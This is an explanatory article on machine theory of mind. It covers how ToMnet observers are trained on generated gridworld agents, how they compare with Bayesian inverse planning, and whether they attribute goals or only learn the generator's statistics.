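# Theory-of-mind networks trained on generated agents: do they attribute goals or learn the statistics of the generator?

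## How an observer is trained on a population of generated agents

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an everyday example in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*. When someone walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it, we conclude that they are hungry and were looking for food, though we saw only their actions. Psychologists disagree about how people do this. According to "theory-theory", a child forms hypotheses about other people and tests them against experience, much as a scientist would. According to "simulation theory", we reason as we would if we had the other person's beliefs and desires.

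Cuzzolin (2026) reviews that dispute in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* and then defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping from agents to models. Each model takes a situation and returns "insights" about the agent in it, such as what the agent intends or will probably decide.

A theory-of-mind network is a neural network that learns such a mapping from examples. It acts as an observer, taking a few episodes of an unfamiliar agent's behaviour as input and predicting what that agent will do next, and sometimes what it believes. The best-known one is ToMnet, from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained it entirely on artificial agents. A computer program, the agent generator, made random choices to produce those agents and the small worlds they acted in.

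Observers are trained on artificial agents instead of people partly because they need so many examples. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the cognitive scientist Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The other reason is that people's mental states are hidden. Cuzzolin thinks it hard, perhaps impossible, to imagine training a machine on "true" mental states, because in any realistic case nobody has a record of them. In a simulation, the programmer does. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that research must therefore start with simulation, because without ground-truth labels nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned something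 in behaviour that merely correlates with them.

### The training loop

ToMnet's agents live in gridworlds, boards of 11 by 11 squares with a few randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Stepping onto an object consumes it and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 31 steps (51 in the harder experiments). Training then repeats the following steps.

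1. The generator picks an agent from its population.
2. It makes several gridworlds, each with its own random layout, and lets the agent act in them. The recordings are the agent's past episodes.
3. It makes one more gridworld and lets the same agent loose there. This is the current episode. In the experiments with more complicated agents, the program cuts the recording at a random moment.
4. The observer receives the past episodes, the current episode up to the cut, and the state of the board at that point. It outputs predictions about the rest.
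5. The training algorithm compares the predictions with what the agent really did and adjusts the network's weights a little, so that the same predictions would have come out better.
6. The loop starts again with other agents.

In some experiments the observer sees between zero and ten of an agent's past episodes, sometimes only one board and one move from each. For the more complicated agents, it sees four complete episodes. Rabinowitz and colleagues used two million batches of 16 agents in every experiment except the simplest, and the figure of 32 million evidently comes from multiplying these two numbers.

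### What an agent consists of

The formal description separates the world from whoever acts in it. A world is a triple $\mathcal{M}_j = (S_j, A_j, T_j)$: the possible states of the board, the available actions, and the rule that determines what each action does. Everything else belongs to the agent:

$$\mathcal{A}_i = (\Omega_i, \omega_i, R_i, \gamma_i, \pi_i)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the observation function, which determines how much of the board the agent observes, and $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations it could have. The reward function $R_i$ determines when the agent gains or loses points. The discount factor $\gamma_i$ sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. The policy $\pi_i$ is the probability of each action given what the agent has observed. The standard formalism makes reward a property of the task. Making it a property of the agent lets two agents on the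 same board have different goals for the observer to learn about.

The observer receives the full board at every step and every move the agent makes, but none of these five components and no label identifying the agent. Anything it encodes about the agent's rewards or eyesight therefore has to come from the agent's behaviour.

An agent has partial observability when its observation function gives it only part of the board. Many of ToMnet's agents see only a five-by-five window of squares centred on themselves. An agent with a memory can remember where it saw an object, but if the object moves while outside the window, the agent keeps heading for the old position. The observer receives the whole board as input, so in this case it has more information than the agent. To predict well, it must disregard facts the agent could not have had, although its input doesn't mark where the window ends.

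Rabinowitz and colleagues used several families of agents, which they call species. Agents of one species are built the same way but differ in parameters such as preferences or random seed.

The simplest agents have no goals. Each chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities, whatever the board looks like. The generator draws these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of picking random proportions that add up to one. When the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ is 0.01, nearly all the probability lands on one action, so one agent almost always moves left and another almost always moves up. When $\alpha$ is 3, the probability is usually spread more evenly across the five actions.

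The second kind of agent plans its route. Each agent has a fixed reward for each of the four objects, again drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.01$, so in practice one object has nearly all the reward. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and each bump into a wall a penalty of 0.05. The agent finds the optimal route for its own rewards and penalties by value iteration, which calculates the value of every square so that the agent can move towards higher values. In one variant, a fifth of the agents have a penalty of 0.5 per move, so they generally go to the nearest object.

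The third kind are neural networks that learned by trial and error to visit a "subgoal" square first and then consume a preferred object. Some are blind, some see a window but have no memory, and some have both a window and memory. For each combination of eyesight and architecture, the researchers trained 33 networks from different random seeds, kept the 20 that earned the most reward, and put ten in the training set and ten in the test set. They then quadrupled each set by swapping colour channels in the agents' input, so that a network that had learned to seek blue now sought pink. This gave 40 training agents and 40 held-out agents per condition. The observer never sees the held-out agents in training, but they closely resemble the agents it does see because they were designed and trained the same way from different seeds, which matters for later tests.

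### The three modules

ToMnet consists of a character net, a mental-state net and a prediction net.

The character net reads the past episodes. It turns each episode $\tau_{ij}$ (agent $i$, episode $j$) into a short vector by means of a learned function $f_\theta$, and adds the vectors up:

$$e_{\text{char},i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_{ij})$$

The result is the character embedding, which summarizes the agent in two numbers in some experiments and eight in others. When there are no past episodes, it is the zero vector. Because it is a sum, it carries no information about the order of the episodes. This restriction is mild for agents whose preferences never change, but infants do seem to be sensitive to order. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes a finding by Duh and Wang that 14-month-olds will attribute a goal to a person who acts inconsistently,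 provided the first three actions were all on the same object. If each action counts as an episode, a character net of this form cannot distinguish that sequence from the same actions in a different order.

The mental-state net reads the current episode $\tau_{ik}$ up to the step before the cut, together with the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental},i} = g_\phi\big([\tau_{ik}]_{0:t-1},\ e_{\text{char},i}\big)$$

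Its output, the mental-state embedding, is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 121 squares. It has 3,872 numbers in all, compared with eight in the character embedding, so it can hold a lot of detail about where things were and what the agent has passed. Rabinowitz and colleagues left this module out for the first two kinds of agent because the query was always the opening position of a new board, so there was no current behaviour to summarise.

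The prediction net takes both embeddings and the present state of the board, $x_t$, and produces the predictions. For the next action it estimates the agent's policy:

$$\hat{\pi}(\cdot \mid x_t,\ e_{\text{char}},\ e_{\text{mental}})$$

In Cuzzolin's terms, the character net performs the step from agent to model. When its embedding of an agent is held fixed, the prediction net maps situations to predictions about that agent.

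The names "character" and "mental state" slightly overstate what the modules are trained to represent. The names reflect which recordings each module gets. The character module gets the old ones, and the mental-state module gets the current one. The training algorithm adjusts all three modules together to reduce one shared error, so each embedding will hold whatever helps the predictions, which need not be a personality in the first or a belief in the second.

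### What the observer predicts, and how it is scored

The first target is the next action, as five probabilities. The second is consumption: for each object, the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. The third is a map of where the agent will spend its time, which goes by the name of successor representation. For a discount factor $\gamma$ and a square $s$,

$$SR_\gamma(s) \propto \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{1}[s_{t+k} = s]$$

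The bracketed term counts 1 if the agent stands on $s$ after $k$ more steps and 0 if it does not, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and the sign $\propto$ means that one still has to scale the map so that it sums to one. In words: follow the agent to the end of the episode, mark each square it occupies, and mark more faintly the later it gets there. ToMnet predicts three such maps. At $\gamma = 0.5$ a square that the agent reaches after ten steps has a weight of about 0.001 before scaling, so the map shows only the next few moves. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the same square has a weight of 0.90 and the map shows nearly the whole remaining route. The middle map uses 0.9. (This $\gamma$ belongs to the prediction target and is separate from the agent's own discount factor.)

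The loss for the next action is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the action the agent in fact took:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action},i} = -\log \hat{\pi}(a_t \mid x_t,\ e_{\text{char},i},\ e_{\text{mental},i})$$

An observer that gives each of the five actions equal probability has a loss of 1.61. The loss falls to 0.11 if it gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, and rises to 4.6 if it gives that action 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, and the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each action occurs, given what the observer has seen. The loss for consumption has the same form, summed over the objects. The loss for the occupancy maps is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the predicted map equals the true one. The three losses have equal weight.

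None of the observer's prediction targets includes the reward function. The observer could predict perfectly without any internal quantity that a reader would recognise as the agent's goal. However, the consumption target comes close to a goal label, since a planning agent with a clear path consumes the object it wanted. An observer trained on this target therefore gets more information about goals than the phrase "from behaviour alone" may suggest.

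Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained two variants. In one they added a fourth target, the agent's beliefs. They had trained their neural-network agents to report where they took each object to be, as a distribution over the 121 squares plus the possibility that the object was absent, and the observer had to predict that report. Here the simulation supplies exactly the label that real life withholds, and the researchers themselves doubt that the method would scale in this form. In the other variant they added a penalty on the amount of information in the embeddings. Each embedding becomes a Gaussian distribution $q$, and the loss grows with its distance from a fixed standard Gaussian $p$:

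$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bottleneck}} = \beta D_{KL}\big(q(e_{\text{char}})\,\|\,p(e_{\text{char}})\big) + \beta D_{KL}\big(q(e_{\text{mental}})\,\|\,p(e_{\text{mental}})\big)$$

Training then penalizes the network for every distinction it draws between agents, so a distinction is worth keeping only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This was meant to make the embeddings easier for people to read.

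Later work has often relied more on direct labels. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) cites ToMnet as its model for learning about others, but trains its own network on labelled intentions. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, the environment labels whether a player intends to pick up an onion, and the network learns to output the probability of that label.

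### Why this counts as learning to learn

ToMnet's training loop keeps switching agents and provides only a handful of episodes of each. This prevents the network from learning to predict just one agent, as it would if it were trained on thousands of episodes of that agent alone. Each agent is a separate small learning problem, and over the two million batches the network gets better at solving these problems quickly, which is called meta-learning.

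The observer's weights stay fixed after training. It adapts to a new agent only through its embeddings. When it reads the agent's past episodes, the character embedding moves away from zero and the predictions change accordingly.

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this division of labour in Bayesian terms, where a prior is the set of probabilities held before seeing the data and a posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. The weights, which they call a "general theory of mind", work as a prior because they encode what the agents in the training population have in common. Even when given no past episodes, the observer predicts, for instance, that an agent shut in with one accessible object will consume it. The embedding, which they call an "agent-specific theory of mind", works as a posterior because it encodes what distinguishes this agent from the rest.

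This vocabulary needs two qualifications. First, the claim is that the network's predictions should match those of someone who kept a list of possible agents with their odds. The basic version of ToMnet contains no such list, and the eight numbers are not a probability distribution over agents. Second, the prior is over the generator's agents, so "general" means general to that population. An observer trained only on agents that nearly always move in one direction will have a very different general theory from one trained on planners.

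### The alternative: inverse planning

The older approach writes the theory of other agents down by hand. In inverse planning, the modeller specifies a roughly rational planner, that is, a rule for how likely each action would be if the agent had a given goal and given beliefs, and then uses Bayes' rule to run the planner backwards from the observed actions to the goals and beliefs that would best explain them. Doering and colleagues supply a compact version for pedestrians on a map of 24 possible destinations. The probability of goal $g$ after a path $v_0, \dots, v_t$ is

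$$P(g \mid v_0,\dots,v_t) \propto P(g)\prod_{s=0}^{t-1} P(v_{s+1}\mid v_s, g), \qquad P(v\mid u,g) \propto \exp(-\beta\,\text{dist}(g,v))$$

The prior $P(g)$ comes from how often this person went to each place before. Under the second formula, the walker tends to step from any point $u$ to a neighbouring point $v$ that is closer to the goal, and $\beta$ sets how strictly. Suppose a café and a library lie four steps away in opposite directions, both are equally likely beforehand, and $\beta$ is 1. The walker takes one step towards the café, which leaves the café three steps away and the library five. A café-goer would take that step with probability $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-5}) = 0.88$ and a library-goer with probability 0.12, so the probability that the walker is heading for the café rises to 88 per cent. A second step the same way raises it to 98 per cent. The method can also infer beliefs. In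 the food-truck experiments of Baker and colleagues, which Mao and colleagues describe, a figure who cannot see every parking place walks across a campus to buy lunch, and the model infers from the path both which truck the figure wants and where it believes the trucks to be.

Such a Bayesian model attributes goals by construction. The goal is a named variable, and one can change it, or add a wall, and recompute what the agent would do. The weak point is the planner, because someone has to write it and it has to resemble the real agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-crafted models of "noisy-rational planners" and to learn both the agent model and the inference from scratch. They expected hand-crafting to become less tractable as tasks and agents grew more complex. They also cared about speed, since a Bayesian model does a lot of computation for every new agent, while a trained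 network does its inference in one pass.

Doering and colleagues compared an inverse planner with their own neural network, which had no built-in knowledge of how walkers move. They made the simulated walkers take near-shortest routes, as the planner's formula assumes. Given the complete path, the planner named the right destination in 93.1 per cent of cases and the network in 55.6 per cent. An explicit planner is thus very strong when its assumptions are true. Given half the path, when knowledge of the person's habits counts for more, the network was level or slightly ahead, at 36.3 per cent to 34.8. Researchers have since begun to combine the two approaches. *MindZero* (2026) trains a neural model to infer which two coloured blocks a person in a gridworld means to bring together, and uses a planner during training to score how likely the person's actions would be under each candidate goal.

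### Tracking the ball or tracking the left

An inverse planner represents goals, even if it infers the wrong ones, but whether a trained observer represents them at all is an open question. An infant study that Woodward published in 1998 is the clearest introduction to that question. An actor sits before two toys and repeatedly reaches for the same one, say the ball on the left rather than the bear on the right, until the infants lose interest. Then, out of their sight, the toys swap places. The actor now reaches either to the left as before, but for the bear, or to the right, along a new path, for the ball. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) recounts that infants of six and nine months looked longer at the familiar movement to the different toy. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants had apparently expected her to keep reaching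 for the ball. Nine-month-olds who had instead watched an inanimate object about the size of an arm touch the toy did not show this pattern.

An observer that tracks goals predicts a reach for the ball, while one that tracks movement predicts a reach to the left. These predictions are the same until the toys are rearranged, so no number of trials with the original layout can distinguish the two observers.

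Goal attribution means predicting an agent's behaviour by representing its goal in a way that can be combined with new obstacles, layouts and beliefs. The observer may instead have learned generator statistics, which are regularities that link past to future behaviour in the generator's agents but may fail for other agents.

ToMnet's prediction after the swap depends on the agents it trained on. If it trained on the goalless species, where one agent always goes left and another always goes up, it should predict a reach to the left, which is the correct inference for that population. If it trained on the planners, it should predict a reach for the ball. The generator puts the objects in new random places in every episode, so the colour of the object is a good guide to a planner's next move and the direction of an earlier move is a poor one.

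The second observer appears to attribute a goal, and perhaps it does, but it could also be relying on regularities in the generator. Each agent ends up at the same colour as before, its preferences never change, and nearly all of its reward sits on one object out of four. A network could exploit all of this without learning anything it could recombine to handle a kind of barrier that the generator never builds. Woodward's swap was informative because, within the experiment, the infants had seen the toys in only one arrangement. An observer trained on shuffled boards has already seen millions of swaps, so a test that separates the two explanations must use a change that the generator never makes.

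## What the training objective guarantees, and what it leaves open

One can work out mathematically which predictions minimize an observer's training loss. They are the same predictions a Bayesian would make if they knew how the generator makes its agents. If those agents plan towards goals, these predictions agree with inverse planning on every case the generator can produce. The loss doesn't constrain the observer's predictions on cases the generator never produces.

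### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Let $z$ stand for everything the generator fixed when it made an agent, such as its rewards and its way of planning. Let $h$ stand for everything the observer receives: the agent's past episodes, the current episode up to the cut, and the present board. From $h$ the observer computes a probability $q(a\mid h)$ for each possible next action $a$. Its average log loss over everything the generator produces is

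$$L(q)=\sum_z P(z)\sum_h P(h\mid z)\sum_a P(a\mid z,h)\,\big[-\log q(a\mid h)\big]$$

The observer never receives $z$, so it must give the same prediction for every agent that could have produced $h$. One can therefore sum over the agents first, which leaves

$$L(q)=\sum_h P(h)\Big[H\big(P(\cdot\mid h)\big)+D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the next action is to anyone who has only $h$, and no observer can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the observer's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore lowest when

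$$q(a\mid h)=P(a\mid h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,P(a\mid z,h),\qquad P(z\mid h)\propto P(z)\,P(h\mid z)$$

This is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next action averaged over all possible agents, with each agent weighted by how plausible it is after the observations. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives the result for any network that learns to predict sequences from many different sources.

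Bayes' rule comes from the way the training cases are sampled and is not programmed into the network. Suppose a generator makes left-goers and right-goers in equal numbers. Left-goers move left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, and right-goers do the reverse. The observer sees an agent move left once. Because the two kinds are equally common, 90 per cent of the training cases that begin this way involve a left-goer. The next move is then to the left in $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82$ per cent of these cases. An observer that gives left a probability of 0.82 has an average loss of 0.47 here. An observer that assumes the agent is a left-goer and answers 0.9 has an average loss of 0.50, and the difference is the KL term.

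The same reasoning covers ToMnet's other targets. The best prediction for consumption is the posterior probability that the agent will consume each object, and the best occupancy map is the average of the maps that the plausible agents would produce. A flexible enough observer can reach all these minima at once, so weighting the losses equally creates no conflict. The information penalty, however, moves the minimum away from the posterior predictive, because the observer can now reach a lower total loss by ignoring differences between agents that barely affect its predictions.

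### What a real network needs to get there

All of this applies at the minimum of the training objective, which a real network may not reach. Ortega and colleagues assume that the network can represent the best predictor, trains on many samples, and reaches the minimum. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) list what can go wrong in practice: too small a network, too little data, poor optimisation, and inputs unlike those in training. They still expect networks to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve.

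On simple tasks the approximation is very good. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used 14 tasks whose best possible behaviour they could calculate. In ten of them a network predicted the next observation from a random source, and in the other four it chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They trained ten recurrent networks per task on episodes of 20 steps, gave each network and the exact Bayesian solution the same observations, and found the two virtually indistinguishable. But these tasks are far simpler than a gridworld with walls and planning agents, where the ideal answer is hard to calculate. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in complex cases the network may be unable to implement the best solution, or training may stop before reaching it.

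ToMnet is trained on a fixed list of agents, with 1,000 per species in the simplest experiment and 40 per condition in the experiments with neural-network agents. The loss is an average over the agents on that list, so its minimum is the posterior predictive for those agents. Predicting a new agent requires some generalisation, even if the same generator produced it.

### Random agents: an exact test

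ToMnet's goalless agents are useful because the ideal prediction has a simple formula. The Dirichlet distribution from which the generator draws an agent's five action probabilities has a density proportional to $\prod_a \pi_a^{\alpha-1}$, where $\pi_a$ is the agent's probability of taking action $a$. If the observer has seen $N$ actions, $n_a$ of them of type $a$, the likelihood of those observations is $\prod_a \pi_a^{n_a}$. Multiplying the two gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $n_a+\alpha$. Its mean is the posterior predictive:

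$$P(\text{next action}=a\mid h)=\frac{n_a+\alpha}{N+5\alpha}$$

The ideal observer starts as though it had already seen each action $\alpha$ times. One real observation therefore largely determines its next prediction when $\alpha$ is 0.01, but changes the prediction little when $\alpha$ is 3, because the observer then starts with the equivalent of 15 observed actions, spread evenly.

Before any observation, every action has a probability of 0.2 under both species. After the agent moves left once, the probability that it moves left again is $1.01/1.05$, about 0.96, for $\alpha=0.01$ and $4/16=0.25$ for $\alpha=3$. After five moves to the left and nothing else, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40. After ten, the second is still only 0.52. Each observer's predictions are correct for its own population, even though both observers have seen the same behaviour.

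Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on each species for 40,000 batches, using past episodes of a single move each. They then plotted the probability that ToMnet gave to an action after the agent had taken it in zero, one or five past episodes, next to the curves from the exact formula. ToMnet's predictions lay close to the curves, and the networks trained on lower values of $\alpha$ did shift their predictions more in response to the same evidence. The network also had to learn that the board is irrelevant for these agents, since it received the whole board as input without any indication that it could ignore the walls and objects.

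That comparison covers only the easiest histories, in which the agent always took the same action. The character embeddings offer some evidence about mixed histories. The ideal observer needs only the counts of the five actions, which ToMnet had to compress into two numbers. Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted those two numbers for many agents after ten observations. Each agent's direction from the centre depended on its most frequent action, and its distance from the centre increased with how often it had taken that action.

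### An observer that meets the wrong species

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested each ToMnet observer on species it had not trained on. They measured the average KL divergence between the agents' true action probabilities and the observer's predictions after it had seen one action. ToMnet best predicted new agents from the species it had trained on, and its errors on other species followed those of an exact Bayesian observer with the same mistaken prior.

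The formula shows how large such errors can be. The table gives the average log loss of ideal observers after one observed action.

| Observer | Loss on agents with α = 0.01 | Loss on agents with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on α = 0.01 | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| Trained on α = 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Gives every action 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

An observer trained on near-deterministic agents predicts variable agents more than twice as badly as uniform guessing does. After seeing a variable agent move left once, it gives each of the other four actions a probability of less than one in a hundred, but the agent takes one of those actions three times out of four. An observer trained on variable agents is too cautious when predicting near-deterministic ones, but it still beats uniform guessing.

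In both cases, the observer correctly combines its evidence with a prior that is false for these agents. This is the clearest example in the ToMnet experiments of an observer learning the generator's statistics, because these agents have no goals to attribute.

A wider generator helps. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on both species together, and it learned to identify the species it was observing and adjust its predictions. An ideal observer of an even mixture can learn nothing about the species from the first action, since any action has a probability of one in five under both. It therefore predicts a repeat with a probability of about 0.61, the average of 0.96 and 0.25. If the second action matches the first, the probability that the agent is near-deterministic rises from 50 to 79 per cent, and if it differs, that probability falls to 5 per cent. After five identical actions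 it is 99 per cent. The researchers gave the observers five past actions in this test, which is plenty to tell the species apart.

### A wrong prior and a missing hypothesis

More observation can correct a wrong prior. As $N$ grows, the counts in the formula outweigh $\alpha$, and both observers converge on the agent's true probabilities. Ortega and colleagues show more generally that if the generator makes an agent with probability $P(z)$, the ideal observer's total loss on that agent exceeds the loss of an observer who knew the agent from the start by at most $-\log P(z)$, however long the observation lasts. For an agent that the generator makes once in a thousand times, the total excess is at most 6.9.

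For an agent that the generator never makes, $P(z)$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Suppose an agent strictly alternates between left and right. A person could predict it perfectly after a few moves. The ideal observer for random agents only counts actions, so it gives left and right a probability of about one half each, whether it has seen ten moves or ten million. It never learns the pattern because alternation isn't among the hypotheses it averages over.

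Genewein and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of novelty. A coin whose exact bias never occurred in training is not really new to a network trained on coins with biases drawn from the whole range. A source is substantially new if predicting it requires behaviour that none of the predictors in the training mixture has. The network's predictions may remain suboptimal however much data from such a source it is conditioned on, but changing its weights may make them optimal.

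They also found a limit that applies even when each source is familiar. They trained networks on sequences of coin flips, with every bias equally likely. They then searched for an opening sequence that would make the network predict optimally for a coin whose bias was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, but found none. A long opening sequence makes an ideal predictor settle on one bias, so it cannot keep both possibilities open. Retraining the weights on the new coins did work.

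In ToMnet, the past episodes serve as the opening sequence. The observer can use them to identify the agent, but they can't change what it has learned about agents in general, because that is stored in its weights.

### When the agents plan

The planning agents differ from the random ones in a single respect that matters here: $z$ now contains a reward function. If $\pi_R$ is the policy that value iteration produces for reward function $R$, and $x$ is the present board, the posterior predictive becomes

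$$P(a\mid h)=\int P(R\mid h)\,\pi_R(a\mid x)\,dR$$

An observer at the minimum of its loss makes the same predictions as an inverse planner that uses the generator's planner and reward distribution. Such an inverse planner infers which reward functions are plausible from an agent's behavior, then averages over what planners with each of them would do next. The observer might predict better than an inverse planner written by a person, who would have to guess both the planner and the reward distribution.

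Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore describe ToMnet on these agents as "effectively performing few-shot inverse reinforcement learning", which means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The word "effectively" matters because the equation specifies only the output, and ToMnet need not infer the reward function to produce it.

In principle, a lookup table that listed the correct probabilities for every possible history and board could also reach the minimum, and no entry in it would stand for a goal. ToMnet is not such a table. Even without walls, there are about 24 billion ways to place an agent and four different objects on a board of 121 squares, and training on the planners used only 32 million cases. The network has to make predictions for boards it has never seen, so it must have learned something much more compact than a list.

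A compact rule could still fall well short of planning. For example, the short rule "head for the colour the agent ended on last time, and step sideways at a wall" may be right on nearly all the boards the generator makes. So success on those boards makes memorisation implausible, but it doesn't show whether the network represents a goal or relies on a good set of shortcuts.

The two could disagree on boards outside the generator's range. Training cannot settle the matter there because, as the second equation of the derivation shows, each case enters the loss with weight $P(h)$. If the generator never produces a case, its weight is zero, and the observer could predict anything there without raising its loss. Very rare cases have almost as little effect. If a certain arrangement of walls comes up once in 100,000 cases, and the observer gives the true action a probability of only 0.01 each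 time, its average loss rises by less than 0.00005.

How the observer handles an unfamiliar case therefore depends on how its architecture and training happen to extend what it has learned. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about combinations of input and memory that never occur in training. In the coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues also tried starting the sequence with arbitrary numbers instead of real heads and tails. Six such inputs led a trained network to better predictions than the best possible sequence of six real flips, and for Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) this worked even on untrained networks. Bayesian theory doesn't describe how a network responds to inputs like these.

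Agents that are themselves neural networks add a further complication. An agent that runs value iteration will plan correctly around any new barrier, so an observer that attributes a goal to it will be right, but a trained agent may get stuck because its training never covered such barriers either. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that their trained agents were competent but not optimal. Assuming that such an agent pursues a goal sensibly could then give a worse prediction than a cruder rule, so one must check what the agent does before marking the observer's answer right or wrong.

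### The same output from different computations

The other way to separate the hypotheses is to look at how the network reaches its predictions. For each of their 14 tasks, Mikulik and colleagues trained a small extra network to translate the trained network's memory state into that of the exact Bayesian solution, and another to do the reverse. They then checked whether translation preserved the outputs.

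Mapping the network's states to those of the Bayesian solution gave correct outputs, but the reverse mapping often gave wrong ones. This is probably because the trained network keeps more information than it needs, which the loss doesn't penalise. For a coin of unknown bias, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so the Bayesian solution is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. The trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, in which case the counts alone don't determine its state.

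With this method, even some untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network gives every history its own state, from which a translator can recover nearly anything. Finding the right quantity inside a network is therefore poor evidence that training put it there or that the network uses it.

### Why behaviour does not fix the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer can predict an agent perfectly in every situation without knowing its goal. They describe an agent as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality, errors and biases. The pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that for every policy and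 every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The proof uses the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

Woodward's experiment with toys is a small example. The actor reaches left when the ball is on the left, and reaches right when the toys have swapped places. Each of the following pairs produces exactly this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches for the toy with the highest reward | Ball 1, bear 0 |
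| Reaches for the toy with the lowest reward | Ball −1, bear 0 |
| Ignores rewards; reaches left in the first arrangement and right in the second | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for reaching left in the first arrangement or right in the second, 0 otherwise |

The top row describes the actor as anyone would. In the second row, she dislikes the ball and always chooses the worst action for getting what she wants. In the third, she has no preferences, and in the last, she enjoys certain arm movements for their own sake.

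Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. Running any compatible pair's planner on its reward yields the policy and takes hardly any extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But one can also build the strange pairs in the last two rows directly from the policy with hardly any extra code, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs. The second row differs from the first by two minus signs, so one can't choose between those two by simplicity either.

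Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation of a human being is more complex than the strange ones, because it must record how strong each human bias is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number influences what people then offer for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this claim about complexity is a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on the programming language used to measure length, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. They reply that in any reasonable language, operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a function are short.

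The result is less damaging for a theory-of-mind network than it sounds. All the pairs in the table predict the same behaviour, and if they still agree when extended to every possible board, they also agree about every new wall. The third pair is short only if the whole policy has a short description. For a planning agent on billions of boards, the shortest description is probably something like "find the best route to the ball". The planner that supposedly ignores rewards would then contain a goal. A network that computed its predictions this way would count as attributing goals in the sense used here, since it could combine the goal with new obstacles.

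The differences become serious when someone uses the inferred reward for something other than prediction. A helper that accepts the first row will hand the actor the ball, while one that accepts the second will take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function compatible with everything it has observed under which it falls short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

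Beliefs can also hide a goal, even when the agent is quite rational. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he holds the unlikely hand. The two goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same action. Reading the procedure in Alice's head would show whether she was calculating about the cards or about Bob, but only if we could be sure which calculation was which.

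### How far simulation escapes the problem

In a simulation, the programmer wrote both the planner and the rewards, so there is a correct answer to check the observer against. For agents that run value iteration, the first row of the table describes the code. The answer is less certain for trained neural-network agents. The programmer knows which behaviour earned reward during training, but the trained network may follow a rule that only roughly matches it.

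Known rewards also don't help an observer if the generator itself is ambiguous. Suppose half the agents seek the object they like best and the other half, because of a fault, seek the one they like least. After a few episodes, an ideal observer will predict every agent's moves with near certainty. If it is also trained to name the agent's favourite object, it will know which object the agent seeks, but the chance that this is the favourite will stay at 50 per cent however many episodes it sees.

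Varied environments resolve many other ambiguities. In one ToMnet generator, a fifth of the agents receive a large penalty for each step and so go to the nearest object. Suppose for simplicity that the other agents always go to their favourite, which is the nearest of the four objects in a quarter of cases. If an agent takes the nearest object in its first episode, the probability that it is step-averse rises from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. A second board helps to tell the two kinds of agent apart only if a different colour is nearest, because then a step-averse agent goes to that colour while the other kind returns to its favourite.

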